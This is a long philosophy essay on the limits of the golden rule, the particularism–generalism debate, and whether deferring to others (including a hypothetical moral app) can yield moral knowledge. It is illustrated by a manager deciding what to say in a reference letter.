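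The patient's place is the hardest to define. Mara might imagine being the one patient whom Tom fails, in which case no risk looks acceptable, even the risk that comes with any new dispatcher. Or she might imagine being a city resident who could need an ambulance some day. That person accepts small risks all the time, and may feel that a man shouldn't lose a job because his father died. The golden rule doesn't determine which of the two Mara should imagine.

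Lawyers know how much depends on whose position jurors imagine themselves in. *Golden Rule introduction* mentions a defence attorney who invites the jury to put themselves in her client's shoes, while the prosecutor would presumably prefer that they imagine being the victim.

Gensler's test may rule out both of Mara's original options. If she imagines herself in Tom's place and is unwilling for a manager to report the deadlines without the reason, she can't consistently do that to him. If she imagines herself in the employer's place and is unwilling for a manager to hide them, she can't consistently do that either. She can look for a third option, such as phoning Tom to ask whether she may give the reason. But if he refuses, she can be consistent only by giving up one of these two attitudes, and she has to decide for herself which one.

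Hare would have her add up everyone's wishes, weighted by their strength, which is the utilitarian calculation again and relies on the same estimates. With a risk of 0.3%, the total is higher for silence than for candour. Someone else who imagined all three people equally well might give priority to whoever stands to lose the most, and would choose candour because a patient could lose far more than Tom.

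Henry Sidgwick wrote that a principle of this kind "manifestly does not give complete guidance" (quoted in Babić, 2022, *The Golden Rule and the Categorical Imperative*). He thought it puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats another person in a way he would complain about if it were done to him. For Mara, this means that if she would complain about a referee who withheld information from her, she needs a good reason to withhold it from the employer, and she has to find that reason outside the rule.

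### The racist hotel owner

The British philosopher Derek Parfit devised a harder case, which Walker and Walker retell. A white hotel owner turns away everyone who isn't white. He says he is following the golden rule, because he would accept it if non-white owners turned white people away from their hotels.

The white hotel owner's mistake is to swap the races but keep his own circumstances. If white people own most of the hotels, he gives up little by agreeing to stay out of the others, while the people he turns away are excluded from most hotels. To take their place, he has to imagine being black in his own town, or living in a world where black people own most of the hotels and exclude whites. Parfit therefore restates the golden rule, asking what treatment a person could "rationally" accept if she were about to take the other person's place and resemble him in every respect that matters.

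Babić cites the philosopher Alan Gewirth's complaint that the golden rule lets people choose how generally to describe their own acts. This is Anscombe's problem about relevant descriptions again. A hotel owner might say he is "letting each owner choose his guests by race," which sounds even-handed. The same act may also be "turning a family away from the last hotel in town," which he would find much harder to accept if he were in that family.

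But the owner might imagine all this properly and say that he would still accept it. Babić thinks that nobody could then use the golden rule against him, because the rule requires only that he sincerely accept the same treatment. He argues that even Hitler could have appealed to it if he was sincerely prepared to die on discovering that he was Jewish.

Gensler would reply that he never thought consistency was enough, and that the golden rule leads reliably to right action only when people also have knowledge and imagination. These conditions rule out most racists, who believe many false things about the people they exclude, but not a racist who has his facts right and doesn't care. Parfit's word "rationally" might rule him out, but then somebody has to judge what a person could rationally accept.

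### Whether anyone can take another's place

The philosopher Dan Flores raises a more basic objection in *The Not So Golden Rule* (2018). Gensler wrote in an ethics textbook that people should imagine themselves "vividly and accurately" in the other person's place, and Flores argues that nobody can do this.

Flores uses the film *Being John Malkovich*, in which a man called Craig crawls through a small door and experiences whatever the actor John Malkovich experiences. If Craig has exactly Malkovich's experiences, including his reactions to them, nothing distinguishes him from Malkovich, and there is no longer a Craig to have those experiences. If Craig still knows that he is Craig, his experience differs from Malkovich's, and he can't tell whether he has got it right. Flores concludes that it is impossible for people to put themselves in someone else's place, so a rule that requires it can't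 be a moral standard.

Gensler would probably reply that the rule doesn't require anyone to become someone else. The judge remains a judge while she considers what should happen to her if she committed a crime, and she needs to imagine only the features that bear on the sentence. Flores anticipates part of this reply and answers that a person who relies on what she merely thinks is relevant can't be accurate, if "accurate" means "precisely factually true".

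That standard is too strict, because we can understand someone's experience accurately without understanding all of it. The parents in the Grimms' story recognized that eating alone made the old man unhappy, and they didn't need to experience supper exactly as he did to see that.

Flores is more convincing about knowledge. Mara may picture Tom's embarrassment in great detail and still be wrong about it, and she has to ask him to find out. Gensler rightly puts knowing before imagining, but McCullough doubts that most people would take the time to learn so much first.

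### The neglected grandfather

Flores also complains that when the rule gives a bad result, its defenders blame the person's desires or say that she overlooked something. He argues that they are then relying on ordinary moral principles, so the rule itself contributes nothing. Tapper reaches a similar conclusion about kindness. If I can see that someone needs help, I don't need to consider what I would want, because "My case is, surely, just another case."

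This is right about people who can already see the need. The parents in the story saw the grandfather at every meal, but they noticed the mess. They had known all the facts for months, yet they saw that he was unhappy only when they thought of themselves eating from wooden bowls. Considerate people may not need to think about themselves first, but for everyone else it can be the quickest way to see what another person needs.

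The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* suggests that the rule's greater role in practice may be to alert people to their everyday self-absorption and their effects on others, more than to tell them what to do. The article also questions whether the rule depends on empathy, since people can follow it by keeping to shared customs of give and take. That may be true among neighbours with good customs, but customs can also be the problem, as they were in the American South.

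In June 1963, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for a law that would open hotels and restaurants to everyone. In a televised address, he asked which white Americans would be content to change the colour of their skin and take a black citizen's place. His viewers already knew about segregation, but he was asking them to imagine it happening to them.

But the golden rule helps only if someone thinks to ask what they would want in the other person's place. John, on Blum's subway, can't ask this about the standing woman because he hasn't noticed her discomfort. The parents didn't ask it until they saw their child with a piece of wood.

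### When one's own wishes stand in for the other's

The rule goes wrong most easily when a person feels no need to find anything out. Walker and Walker describe a doctor who has to explain a grave prognosis. He would want the full truth himself, and giving it works well with a patient who has the strength and family support to prepare for death, but it may be cruel to a patient who has neither. Babić adds that someone who hardly feels pain could use the rule to excuse hurting others, while a very sensitive person could smother them with unwanted care.

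Tapper imagines a carefree man who owes somebody $100. The man asks himself whether he would mind if the debt were owed to him and never repaid, finds that he wouldn't, and concludes that he needn't pay. Hare's version of the golden rule would make him count the lender's wish to have the money back. Tapper objects that the man should pay because he owes the money, whatever either of them wishes.

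Mara could make the same mistake out of kindness. Suppose she is very private and would hate a stranger to know about a death in her family. She leaves the three months out of the reference and doesn't phone Tom, because she is sure she knows how he feels. But Tom talks readily about his father, and he tells the employer about those months at his interview. The employer then rereads the reference and wonders what else Mara has left out.

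## What principles add to judgment, and whether judgment could do without them

Mara has tried three principles, and each time she had to use her own judgment for most of what decided her answer, from the description of her letter to the odds that Tom would fail a patient. Perhaps, then, a person with good judgment doesn't need principles at all. Particularism is the view that moral judgment does not depend on a supply of true general principles, and its opponents are called generalists.

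### McDowell on what a kind person knows

Particularists owe much to John McDowell, although he tends not to use the label. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) asks what a kind person knows. She reliably acts kindly when a situation calls for it, because she sees that it does and not out of blind habit. McDowell calls this ability a reliable sensitivity and counts what it reveals as knowledge. It has to cover more than feelings. Sometimes the important fact is that one person has a right to an act, even though it will upset another, and someone who can't tell when this is so will do wrong out of gentleness. A kind person therefore needs a fair person's sensitivity too. McDowell concludes that the virtues are one complex ability to recognize what situations require.

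McDowell thinks nobody could write this knowledge down as a set of principles that would let each of her decisions be deduced from a principle and a fact. However carefully people drew up such a code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike them as wrong, and not always because they had changed their minds. What they thought all along "was not susceptible of capture in any universal formula".

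He offers this less as a proof than as something that should be obvious to "an unprejudiced eye". He spends far more effort arguing against the prejudice, the belief that people can be consistent only if they are following a rule that someone could state. His argument relies on Wittgenstein's example of the pupil. If even following the rule "add 2" depends on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, moral judgment isn't irrational for depending on such a sense more openly.

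McDowell also explains what guides a good person if a code doesn't. Suppose she is about to leave for a party when she learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. She cares about her friends and likes parties, so either concern could move her. She stays because her friend's trouble stands out as the fact that matters. McDowell thinks nobody could draw up in advance a ranking of concerns that would explain such choices in every predicament. He also doesn't think that a virtuous person always weighs one fact against another. When a courageous person sees that she must stand firm, she does not see the danger as any reason to run.

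The philosopher Paul Churchland argues in *Rules* that a creature with a brain like ours physically could not pick out the relevant rules from an enormous stock and apply them in time to act. He compares moral knowledge to the skill of a pianist or a chess master. His argument counts against the idea that people store their moral knowledge as a list of rules. A utilitarian can accept this argument without giving up her principle if she separates what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do.

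### Dancy on reasons that change sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical view. Vaccarino Bremner sets out a chain of claims from his book *Ethics Without Principles* (2004):

1. If you are causing someone pain, you are doing something wrong.
2. If you are causing someone pain, and the pain is a lawful punishment for a recognized offence, you are not doing something wrong.
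3. If you are causing someone pain as a lawful punishment, but the court convicted that person unjustly, you are doing something wrong.

Each new fact reverses the verdict, although all the earlier facts still hold. In a deduction, new facts can't do this. If all human beings are mortal and Socrates is a human being, then he is mortal whatever else we learn about him. So the first claim can't be a rule without exceptions, and someone who stops at the second will approve of punishing an innocent person.

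Generalists accept that verdicts can reverse. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000), which criticizes particularism, begins with a similar case. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong, learn that this saved a life and think it right, then learn that many more people died as a result and think it wrong again.

The chain does not undermine the kind of principle that the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross defended in 1930. Ross's principles specify what counts for or against an act, not whether the act is right overall. On this view, pain counts against the act in all three cases, but in the second the justice of the punishment outweighs it. This reading is natural because a court needs a good reason to make anyone suffer.

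To refute Ross, Dancy needs a stronger premise, which he calls the holism of reasons and explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. His argument then runs as follows:

1. A feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it.
2. A principle, even one of Ross's, says that a feature counts the same way wherever it occurs.
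3. So reasons don't need principles behind them, and a person who expects a feature to count as it did last time may misjudge the case in front of her.

Examples support the first premise. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in its favour for someone protesting against that law. Wiping a torturer's brow is considerate, but Dancy thinks this doesn't make the act any better.

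Peter Levine, in *applied ethics need not mean applying ethical systems*, recalls Dancy's comparison with painting, in which critics judge a whole picture rather than a splotch of red that might occur in many pictures. Similarly, missed deadlines would usually be a reason to doubt a man's reliability, but Tom's may show only that his father was dying.

Some of these examples are more convincing than others. The drug plainly reverses what the red appearance is evidence for. With the torturer, it is much harder to tell whether the reason to be kind has disappeared or is just small and outweighed, and Ross could say that kindness to a torturer still counts for a little.

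### Principles with exceptions built in

A generalist can respond to each counterexample by adding a condition. For example, a promise gives a reason to act, provided the promised act isn't immoral and nobody extracted the promise by force. Dancy replies that the expanded formula is no longer a reason, and only guarantees that one of its parts is. The fact that nobody forced me to promise doesn't itself count in favour of keeping my word, but enables the promise to do so.

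The distinction is a good one, but a generalist can accept it, because a true guarantee of this kind is still a general truth about morality. Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, points out that holism is consistent with exceptionless generalizations, which only have to sort the possible cases into those where a feature counts for an act, those where it counts against, and those where it doesn't count. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two leading defenders of principles, find an example in Kant of a principle that describes this kind of variation. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), they suggest that, for him, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the categorical imperative permits that happiness, and otherwise counts for nothing.

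Dancy answers that if holism is true, such principles would exist only by "cosmic accident". Schroeder thinks Dancy's real target is the idea that every reason must derive from some feature that is a reason in itself, whatever the circumstances, rather than principles in general. Many moral philosophers have assumed this idea, so the attack is important even though plenty of generalizations would survive it.

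Other philosophers build the exceptions into the principle without listing them. Knoks (2021), in *Moral Principles*, calls these built-in "unless" clauses hedges. In Richard Holton's version, an act is wrong if it is a lie and "that's it", meaning no other principle supersedes this one, given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say that lying is wrong in normal conditions. Conditions may be abnormal because a murderer is at the door, or because everyone is playing a game in which deception is part of the fun.

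A hedge could easily make a principle empty, since "lying is wrong unless it isn't" forbids nothing. Vayrynen (2009), in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, tries to avoid this by including in the principle an account of what makes an exception permissible. A person can then understand the principle without knowing a list of its exceptions. Suppose people keep confidences so that others can speak freely without losing control of what they have said. Mara can then see why she may mention the illness if Tom agrees, but not just because she wants an easier conversation with the employer.

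This is probably the best form for a moral principle to take, though it leaves a lot to judgment. To apply Holton's version, Mara has to know that nothing else in the case matters, and people also say "that's it" when they have overlooked something that does matter, such as the ambulance patients.

### Whether a pattern must be one that people can state

Jackson, Pettit and Smith raise a different objection, about how people learn a word like "right". People learn it from a limited number of examples, then use it for acts they have never come across, and others understand them. If right acts had nothing in common that anyone could describe in non-moral terms, no set of examples could prepare a learner for the next one. Right acts must therefore share a pattern that people can learn.

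Some philosophers reject the view that morality is "shapeless", meaning that the acts a moral word covers share no natural feature. Peter Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, thinks their objection is less compelling than it first appears, but he doesn't claim to have proved that morality is shapeless.

McDowell had discussed the learner twenty years earlier. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few cases, with some talk about why, and the pupil goes on to new cases alone. McDowell agrees that this is remarkable, but thinks it would be just as remarkable, and harder to explain, if the pupil had to guess a universal formula from the same few cases. He prefers to say that the teaching makes the pupil sensitive to new kinds of similarity between situations.

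This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the pupil must be using a formula. It doesn't refute Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because similarities between situations are themselves a pattern. The remaining dispute is over whether people can put the pattern into words, and often they can't. Most of us recognize a friend's voice on the telephone after a few calls, and the sound certainly has a pattern, but hardly anyone could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick out the voice. Harman's point about programs that go straight from old cases to new ones also shows that learning from examples doesn't require finding a rule first.

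A person's failure to state a rule doesn't show that there isn't one. McKeever and Ridge observe that people can "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar is a system of rules.

A generalist might say that every ability in a finite brain has some finite description. Even if this is true, a complete map of Mara's brain would be useless to her as a principle, because she couldn't consult it before writing the letter or cite it to explain herself to Tom. Both sides agree that an endless list pairing every possible situation with a verdict would not count as a set of moral principles, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing.

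So Jackson, Pettit and Smith are probably right that there is a pattern, and McDowell may still be right that no principle short enough to use captures all of it. Dancy's account of moral learning fits this quite well. He compares knowing what cruelty is to knowing the word "and", which does different things in "two and two make four" and in "And what do you think you are doing?", said to a child found downstairs at midnight. Competent speakers understand both uses without a definition that covers them.

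### How principles and cases correct each other

If principles capture only part of what people know, people have to be ready to revise them, but they may also have to revise their judgments about particular cases. The American philosopher John Rawls described this process in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People start from their considered judgments, the ones they make when they are calm and informed and have nothing to gain, and look for principles that account for them. Where the two conflict, they change whichever they have less reason to trust, and they continue until their principles and judgments agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. He also wanted people to compare their principles with rival ones and the arguments for those, so that they do more than make their original opinions consistent.

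Mara might begin with the principle that references should report the record. Tom's case persuades her that a record can mislead without its explanation, so she changes the principle. Then she remembers Lena, whose long absences she reported last year without asking about them. She thought that reference was fair, but it wasn't by her new principle, and she can't find any difference between Lena and Tom except that she likes Tom. Tom's case has corrected her principle, which has in turn corrected her view of Lena's. Vaccarino Bremner's account of revisable maxims describes a similar two-way dependence.

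Richard Brandt, a utilitarian critic of Rawls, objected that making beliefs fit together gives them little support if people had no good reason to hold them in the first place. Rawls's conditions exclude some bad starting points, such as a judgment Mara makes while hoping to please Tom, but not a prejudice that calm, well-informed people share. People may notice such a prejudice when they consider rival principles, but only if they take those principles seriously.

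Henry Richardson's article "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems" (1990) explains how a broad principle can become definite enough to guide an act. Richardson proposes specifying the principle by adding details about who should do what, when, how and to whom. The result must still be a version of the original principle, so that anyone who follows it also follows the original. He offers specification as an alternative to the two methods people usually think are available, which are deducing an answer from a principle and weighing one principle against another by intuition.

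Mara could specify "keep confidences" as "don't tell an outside employer what a member of staff told you in private unless that person agrees". She could specify "be candid with employers" as "don't give them a fact without its explanation if it would mislead them on its own". She would then not have to decide whether confidentiality outweighs candour, because she could satisfy both by phoning Tom.

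Specification can be abused in the same way as Kant's test, since someone could add "unless the employee is a friend of mine". To prevent this, Richardson requires a specification to fit with whatever else a person accepts on reflection, which is Rawls's method again. That rules out the clause about friends for anyone who also believes in fairness, but it may leave several acceptable specifications that require different acts.

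Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin doubted that people needed to agree about principles. In 1974 the US Congress set up a national commission to recommend rules for research on human beings. Jonsen was one of its eleven members, and Toulmin was a consultant to it. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) they report that the commissioners, who came from very different backgrounds, could usually agree about particular kinds of research, such as experiments on children, but appealed to different principles when they explained why. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the commissioners were more certain of their judgments about particular cases than of any theory.

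They used this experience to defend casuistry, which starts from cases where the answer is clear and asks which of them a harder case most resembles. Mara could start from two clear cases. A manager who reveals an employee's illness out of spite does wrong, and so does one who hides from a hospital that a nurse stole drugs. Tom's case resembles the first because he confided an illness, and the second because patients may be at risk. Mara would have to ask which resemblance matters more, taking into account that Tom's missed deadlines, unlike the thefts, had a cause that has ended.

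The commission is good evidence that people can agree on what to do without sharing a theory, but weaker evidence that they can do without principles. The eleven commissioners had a job to finish, which encourages agreement, and they could have agreed on a wrong answer. They also published the Belmont Report, which sets out three principles for research: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher who drafted much of that report, later wrote that the commissioners' discussions moved constantly between principles and cases. If so, they shared broad principles even though they disagreed about the ultimate theories behind them.

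### What principles do for a fallible judge

Dancy calls moral principles "crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need. Even if he is right about such a person, nobody is that sensitive all the time, and people can rarely tell when they are falling short. McKeever and Ridge therefore defend principles as guides, whether or not holism is true. In *Principled Ethics* (Ridge and McKeever, 2006), they argue that people should keep looking for principles even though they don't have a complete set, a view they call "generalism as a regulative ideal".

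Principles are most useful against special pleading, in which people make exceptions in their own favour while sincerely believing they are impartial. Dancy's remedy is to look at the case again, "as hard as one can", and ask whether one is really so different from other people. He admits that this is not infallible, but adds that appealing to principle isn't either. But the person who looks again has the same wishes that misled her the first time. A principle can help because she may have adopted it before she had anything to gain from an exception. If Mara told her staff in January that she would never discuss their private troubles with an outside employer without their consent, she will find it harder to decide in June that a particular case is special. McKeever and Ridge cite the psychologist George Ainslie's evidence that public resolutions help people stop smoking, apparently by blocking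 the thought that one more cigarette makes no difference.

A principle also exposes inconsistency, as it did when Mara remembered Lena. Dancy worries that people then correct the wrong decision. He describes someone who can't make the decision the facts support because it would conflict with an earlier one. Mara could harm Tom just to be consistent with how she harmed Lena. The principle shows only that she can't defend both references, so she has to judge which one to regret.

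Particularists fear that principles distort judgment by pushing complicated situations into familiar categories. Väyrynen (2006), in *Moral Generalism*, treats this charge as separate from the question of whether any principles are true. McKeever and Ridge note that in other fields, simple rules have often predicted outcomes better than experts did. This should reduce confidence in unaided judgment. But researchers in those fields could check the predictions against what happened later, whereas nobody has a similar record of which moral judgments were correct.

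Principles also help people consider those who aren't present. McDowell's comparison of judgment with perception is least convincing here, because nobody can perceive a patient who hasn't yet fallen ill. A sensitive manager may see Tom's distress at once and never think of the other applicant. Mara considered both the patient and the applicant because she applied the principle of utility, and applying it would have led her to do so even when she was tired.

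Finally, principles let people hold one another to account. If Mara says that she never passes on a confidence without asking, Tom can check whether she kept to it and predict what she will do next time. He has little he can dispute if she says only that she looked carefully at the case and saw what to do. Particularists reply that she can justify herself by citing the facts of the case, such as "your father was dying", and Tom can assess that reason. But if she won't say whether it would be a reason for anyone else, he can't tell whether she is treating him fairly.

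This matters most when judgment is really prejudice. According to McDowell, a person may run out of arguments in a hard case and be left saying, "You simply aren't seeing it." A perceptive person may say this truthfully, but a manager who "just sees" that a black applicant wouldn't fit in can say it with equal certainty. McDowell allows for further persuasion, but persuasion works only on someone willing to look again. O'Neill (1998), in *Universalism and particularism*, notes that particularists and their opponents have both found it difficult to explain how judgment works, so an outsider has no agreed way to check whether someone is exercising it. Requiring the manager to state a reason and then asking whether he applied it to white applicants tests his judgment much better than asking how clearly he sees.

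Stated rules can hide prejudice too, especially when they leave the crucial step to an official. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 required voters to read a section of it, or to understand it or give a "reasonable interpretation" when someone read it to them. The rule didn't mention race. White registrars chose the section for each applicant and decided which interpretations were reasonable. For decades they turned away black applicants, including teachers, while passing white applicants who could barely read. Comparing the answers they accepted with those they rejected exposed the discrimination. Congress suspended the tests in the Voting Rights Act of 1965 rather than asking the registrars to use better judgment.

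## Relying on someone else's moral answer

A principle can expose a mistake in Mara's judgment, but she still has to apply it herself. She might prefer to ask somebody who already knows what she should do about Tom's reference. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app called Google Morals that reliably gives the right answers to the moral questions people type in. Howell happily follows Google Maps to a restaurant in New York, but he thinks there is something wrong with relying on Google Morals, and tries to work out what.

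Philosophers call this kind of reliance moral deference. Someone defers when her moral belief depends on the advice of another person or a system rather than on her own grasp of the reasons. She stops deferring once she grasps the reasons herself, even if the advice first led her to the belief. If the app advises Mara to phone Tom, and she then sees for herself that the secret is his to share, she no longer needs the advice and isn't deferring.

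Howell's objection to moral deference is modest. He accepts that young children have to defer, that a sociopath often should, and that an ordinary adult may do wrong by refusing to. He also sees little harm in asking for facts, such as how much an animal can suffer. He is more troubled when someone asks how to weigh the values she already has, and most troubled when she takes a basic value on trust. Even then, he claims only that, other things being equal, it would have been better to reach the belief without deferring.

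### Explanations that Howell rejects

One explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify. To check an adviser's record on moral questions, Mara would already need to know the right answers, so she wouldn't need the adviser. Howell replies that she could check the record on questions she is sure about and, if it is good, trust the adviser on others. He also gives a case in which distrust isn't the problem. Someone with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife was called Lanie should believe it again. But if he has also lost his moral views and learns that he used to think abortion wrong, it would be odd to readopt the belief for that reason, even though he doesn't suspect his former self of lying. The app is also reliable by stipulation, so the difficulty of identifying experts can't explain what is wrong with using it.

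Relying on the app does not seem to take away Mara's autonomy, since she can freely decide to consult it and can freely ignore its advice. Howell points out that everything people do depends on outside influences, so nobody would have autonomy if dependence destroyed it.

Perhaps the problem with relying on someone else's moral answer is that the person then acts for the wrong reason. Howell imagines Sally and Bobby, who both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Her case suggests that someone can learn a moral answer from another person and still act on it for the right reason. That conclusion is too quick, because Sally may have no idea what makes lying wrong, and many philosophers think that acting for the right reason means responding to that.

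The last of these explanations is that deferring means not doing one's job. A patient would worry if her surgeon arrived with a textbook, even if he followed it flawlessly. Gary the Googler similarly looks up every moral question and obeys the answer, because he wants to do right but trusts neither his intuitions nor his patience for moral theory. Howell answers that a surgeon who doubts his competence can resign, and we would stop complaining. Gary could say that he never agreed to be a moral deliberator and is responsibly leaving the work to something better at it. We still wouldn't excuse him, so the comparison with a job doesn't explain our unease.

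Howell mentions only briefly that Gary needs "a sophisticated moral sensibility" to recognize which questions are moral ones. This limits the app more than he suggests, because even an app that answers every question correctly depends on someone to ask the right one. John, who overlooked the woman's discomfort on the subway, would never think to consult the app. If Mara asks whether she may leave out the three bad months, she will get a correct "no" but won't learn that she should phone Tom.

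### Hills on moral understanding

The British philosopher Alison Hills has developed the explanation that Howell takes most seriously. She grants that people can gain moral knowledge by being told, but thinks they usually don't gain moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes this grasp as a set of six abilities. Suppose Mara should ask Tom before explaining the three months, because he told her about his father in confidence. If she understands this, she can:

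1. follow someone else's explanation of why she should ask him;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that she should ask him, given that he spoke in confidence;
4. reach a similar conclusion from a similar fact, for instance about an employee who confided that he was getting divorced;
5. give the right reason when told that she should ask Tom;
6. give the right reason in the similar case.

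Hills compares these abilities to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which people learn by practising and rarely from a description. She thinks they are valuable partly because they help people judge correctly next time. They also affect how much credit a person deserves. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does it only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to what makes it right, so in her view his action has no moral worth.

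Howell doubts that a lack of understanding fully explains what is wrong with deferring on moral questions, and he invents several characters to show why. Sam has written two excellent dissertations, one defending utilitarianism and one attacking it. He asks Google Morals which view is true, is told "utilitarianism", and concludes that he should take a healthy man's organs to save five other people. If utilitarianism is true, Sam can explain his conclusion as well as anyone, yet something is still wrong with how he reached it. Urkel knows moral theory equally well but has no moral intuitions, so he has to look up whether causing needless pain is bad. Alastair reasons carefully from his own intuitions but makes a subtle mistake and reaches a false conclusion. He can't understand why it is true, because it isn't, but he doesn't have the failing of someone who defers.

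Unsophisticated Ursula is the most persuasive of Howell's characters. She reliably does the right thing and feels the right way about it, but she can't follow complicated moral explanations and leaves the theory to others. Howell admires her, and says she lacks four of Hills's six abilities. She keeps the two for reaching the right conclusion, in this case and in similar ones, which surely matter most to the people she deals with. In a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, the philosopher Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding simply is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's emphasis on explanations is too narrow. On that view, Ursula understands morality very well, so she no longer counts against the idea that people who defer lack understanding.

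### What Howell thinks is wrong

Howell's own explanation is about character. A generous person is reliably disposed to give, feels good about giving, and has beliefs about when to give, all of which support one another. A belief she takes from an app can be correct without being connected to her dispositions, feelings or other beliefs.

The need to defer can therefore reveal an existing lack of virtue. While having to look up the way from New York to Boston shows only ignorance, someone who has to look up whether suffering is bad is probably missing the feelings that would have made it clear to him.

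Deferring can also make virtue harder to acquire. Howell compares deferring to learning from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera. You may know that it is great but still have no wish to hear it and feel nothing when you do. Likewise, Mara can learn from the app that she should protect Tom's privacy without caring about it any more. She may also not connect the new belief to her other beliefs, so that she doesn't notice when they conflict or realize that it applies to other employees.

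Hills raises fair objections to this. People can be moved to help the needy after being told they should. They can also form isolated beliefs without deferring to anyone, as when someone "just sees" that stem cell research is acceptable and never connects this to his other beliefs. And trusting a reliable adviser might be the first step towards a belief that later becomes part of one's character.

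Howell could accept most of this, because his usual claim is that deference doesn't guarantee the right feelings and motives, which is much weaker than saying that it prevents them. If Mara phones Tom on the app's instructions and hears how relieved he is to be asked, she may well learn to care about asking. How much an answer harms her character seems to depend largely on what she does afterward.

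### When deferring is the responsible thing to do

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that moral deference is no more suspect than any other kind. She thinks strange examples have misled philosophers, who should look at ordinary ones. In one of her examples, Susan's friends have been playing pranks on a new girl in their class and insist that they are only teasing. Susan knows how the girl has reacted but still can't decide whether the pranks amount to bullying, so she asks another friend and accepts the answer.

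Susan has a good reason not to trust her own judgment, since people make excuses for their friends. If she tries to correct for this, she may overreact to harmless jokes. Hills distinguishes deferring to someone from taking advice, which a person examines critically before accepting. Sliwa replies that Susan may need to avoid further reflection, because it gives her another chance to talk herself into the answer she wants. Mara has the same problem. She is fond of Tom, which gives her a strong motive to decide that the risk to patients is one in 333. A colleague who has never met him might judge the risk better.

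People can also defer because someone else notices things they miss. Hills retells a case from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing it unless it is blatant. When the women he knows call a man sexist and Peter can't see why, Jones thinks he should believe them. Sliwa compares skills like recognizing sexism to reading X-rays. A trainee who has seen only a few X-rays should trust an experienced colleague about which white patches matter, and may learn to tell them apart by doing so.

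Sliwa has a different explanation for the examples that make deference look bad. In one, Sam (not Howell's Sam) sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving her is worth ruining his expensive suit. The call is bizarre, but Sliwa says the fault is Sam's ignorance of something so obvious. Given that ignorance, phoning is the best thing he can do. In another, Eleanor stops thinking about whether eating meat is wrong and accepts a friend's opinion. The problem is that thoughtful people disagree about this, so a different friend might have told her the opposite. Similarly, buyers can't settle whether a painting is really by Monet by picking one of two experts who disagree, but nobody concludes from this that trusting art experts is wrong in general.

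Sliwa and Howell both think that needing to ask about the drowning child reveals a defect that was there before the phone call. Howell also thinks that something may still be missing after the call, and Sliwa's examples don't rule that out. Susan now knows that her friends are bullies, but she may be no better at recognizing bullying next time.

Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, argues more generally that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimize their risk of doing wrong. If Mara knows that an adviser is more likely than she is to be right, she gambles with the interests of Tom and the patients by refusing to listen. She may therefore be morally required to defer.

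Enoch agrees that deference still seems "fishy". *Moral Deference* summarizes his explanation, which is that moral emotions respond to the particular things that are good or bad, not to the mere fact that something is right or wrong. We want Mara to care about Tom's privacy and the patients' lives. If she has only the app's verdict, she can care about doing whatever is right, but the verdict gives her nothing more specific to care about.

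Hills allows that some people should defer. She compares them to someone who can't stop at one glass of wine and so shouldn't copy the moderate drinker by having one. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post, argues that the value of understanding gives people no general reason to refuse reliable moral testimony. Mara, for example, can phone Tom today because the app told her to and work out the reason tomorrow. So Howell, Hills, Sliwa and Enoch could all agree that Susan was right to ask. They disagree about whether she has lost anything by needing to ask, which matters much more if she asks every day.

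### Telling and showing

Landes and colleagues distinguish learning by deference from learning by inspiration, in which someone prompts a person to see a thing for herself. For example, when Rahij notices the rain, he can tell Sonja about it (deference) or get her to look out of the window (inspiration). Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, makes much the same distinction between transmission, which gives a learner second-hand knowledge, and propagation, which gives her first-hand knowledge.

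Showing doesn't require a trustworthy source. In another of Landes and colleagues' examples, Rahij and Sonja have a running joke of accusing each other of botching the statistics in new papers. One day the joke makes Sonja think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Rahij didn't know about the mistake, but that doesn't matter because she can check it herself. Even a chatbot with no moral knowledge could help Mara this way, by asking whether anyone besides Tom and the employer is affected.

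But showing depends on the person's ability to see what they are shown. Peter may not see what was wrong with his remark even after his friends point to it. Susan's friend can describe the new girl's face, but Susan may explain it away. In the cases where Sliwa and Jones recommend deferring, showing has failed or is likely to fail because the person's own judgment needs correcting. A sensible adviser would try showing first, then tell the person the answer if showing didn't work or there was no time for it.

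Landes and colleagues mention another objection to deferring, from the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment, and that those who always defer free-ride on everyone else's efforts. Communities find their mistakes partly because many people are looking for them. Google Morals is never wrong, so nobody would need to check it, but any real adviser makes mistakes, and if everybody deferred to the same one, they would all repeat its mistakes.

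### Answers that displace a person's own reasons

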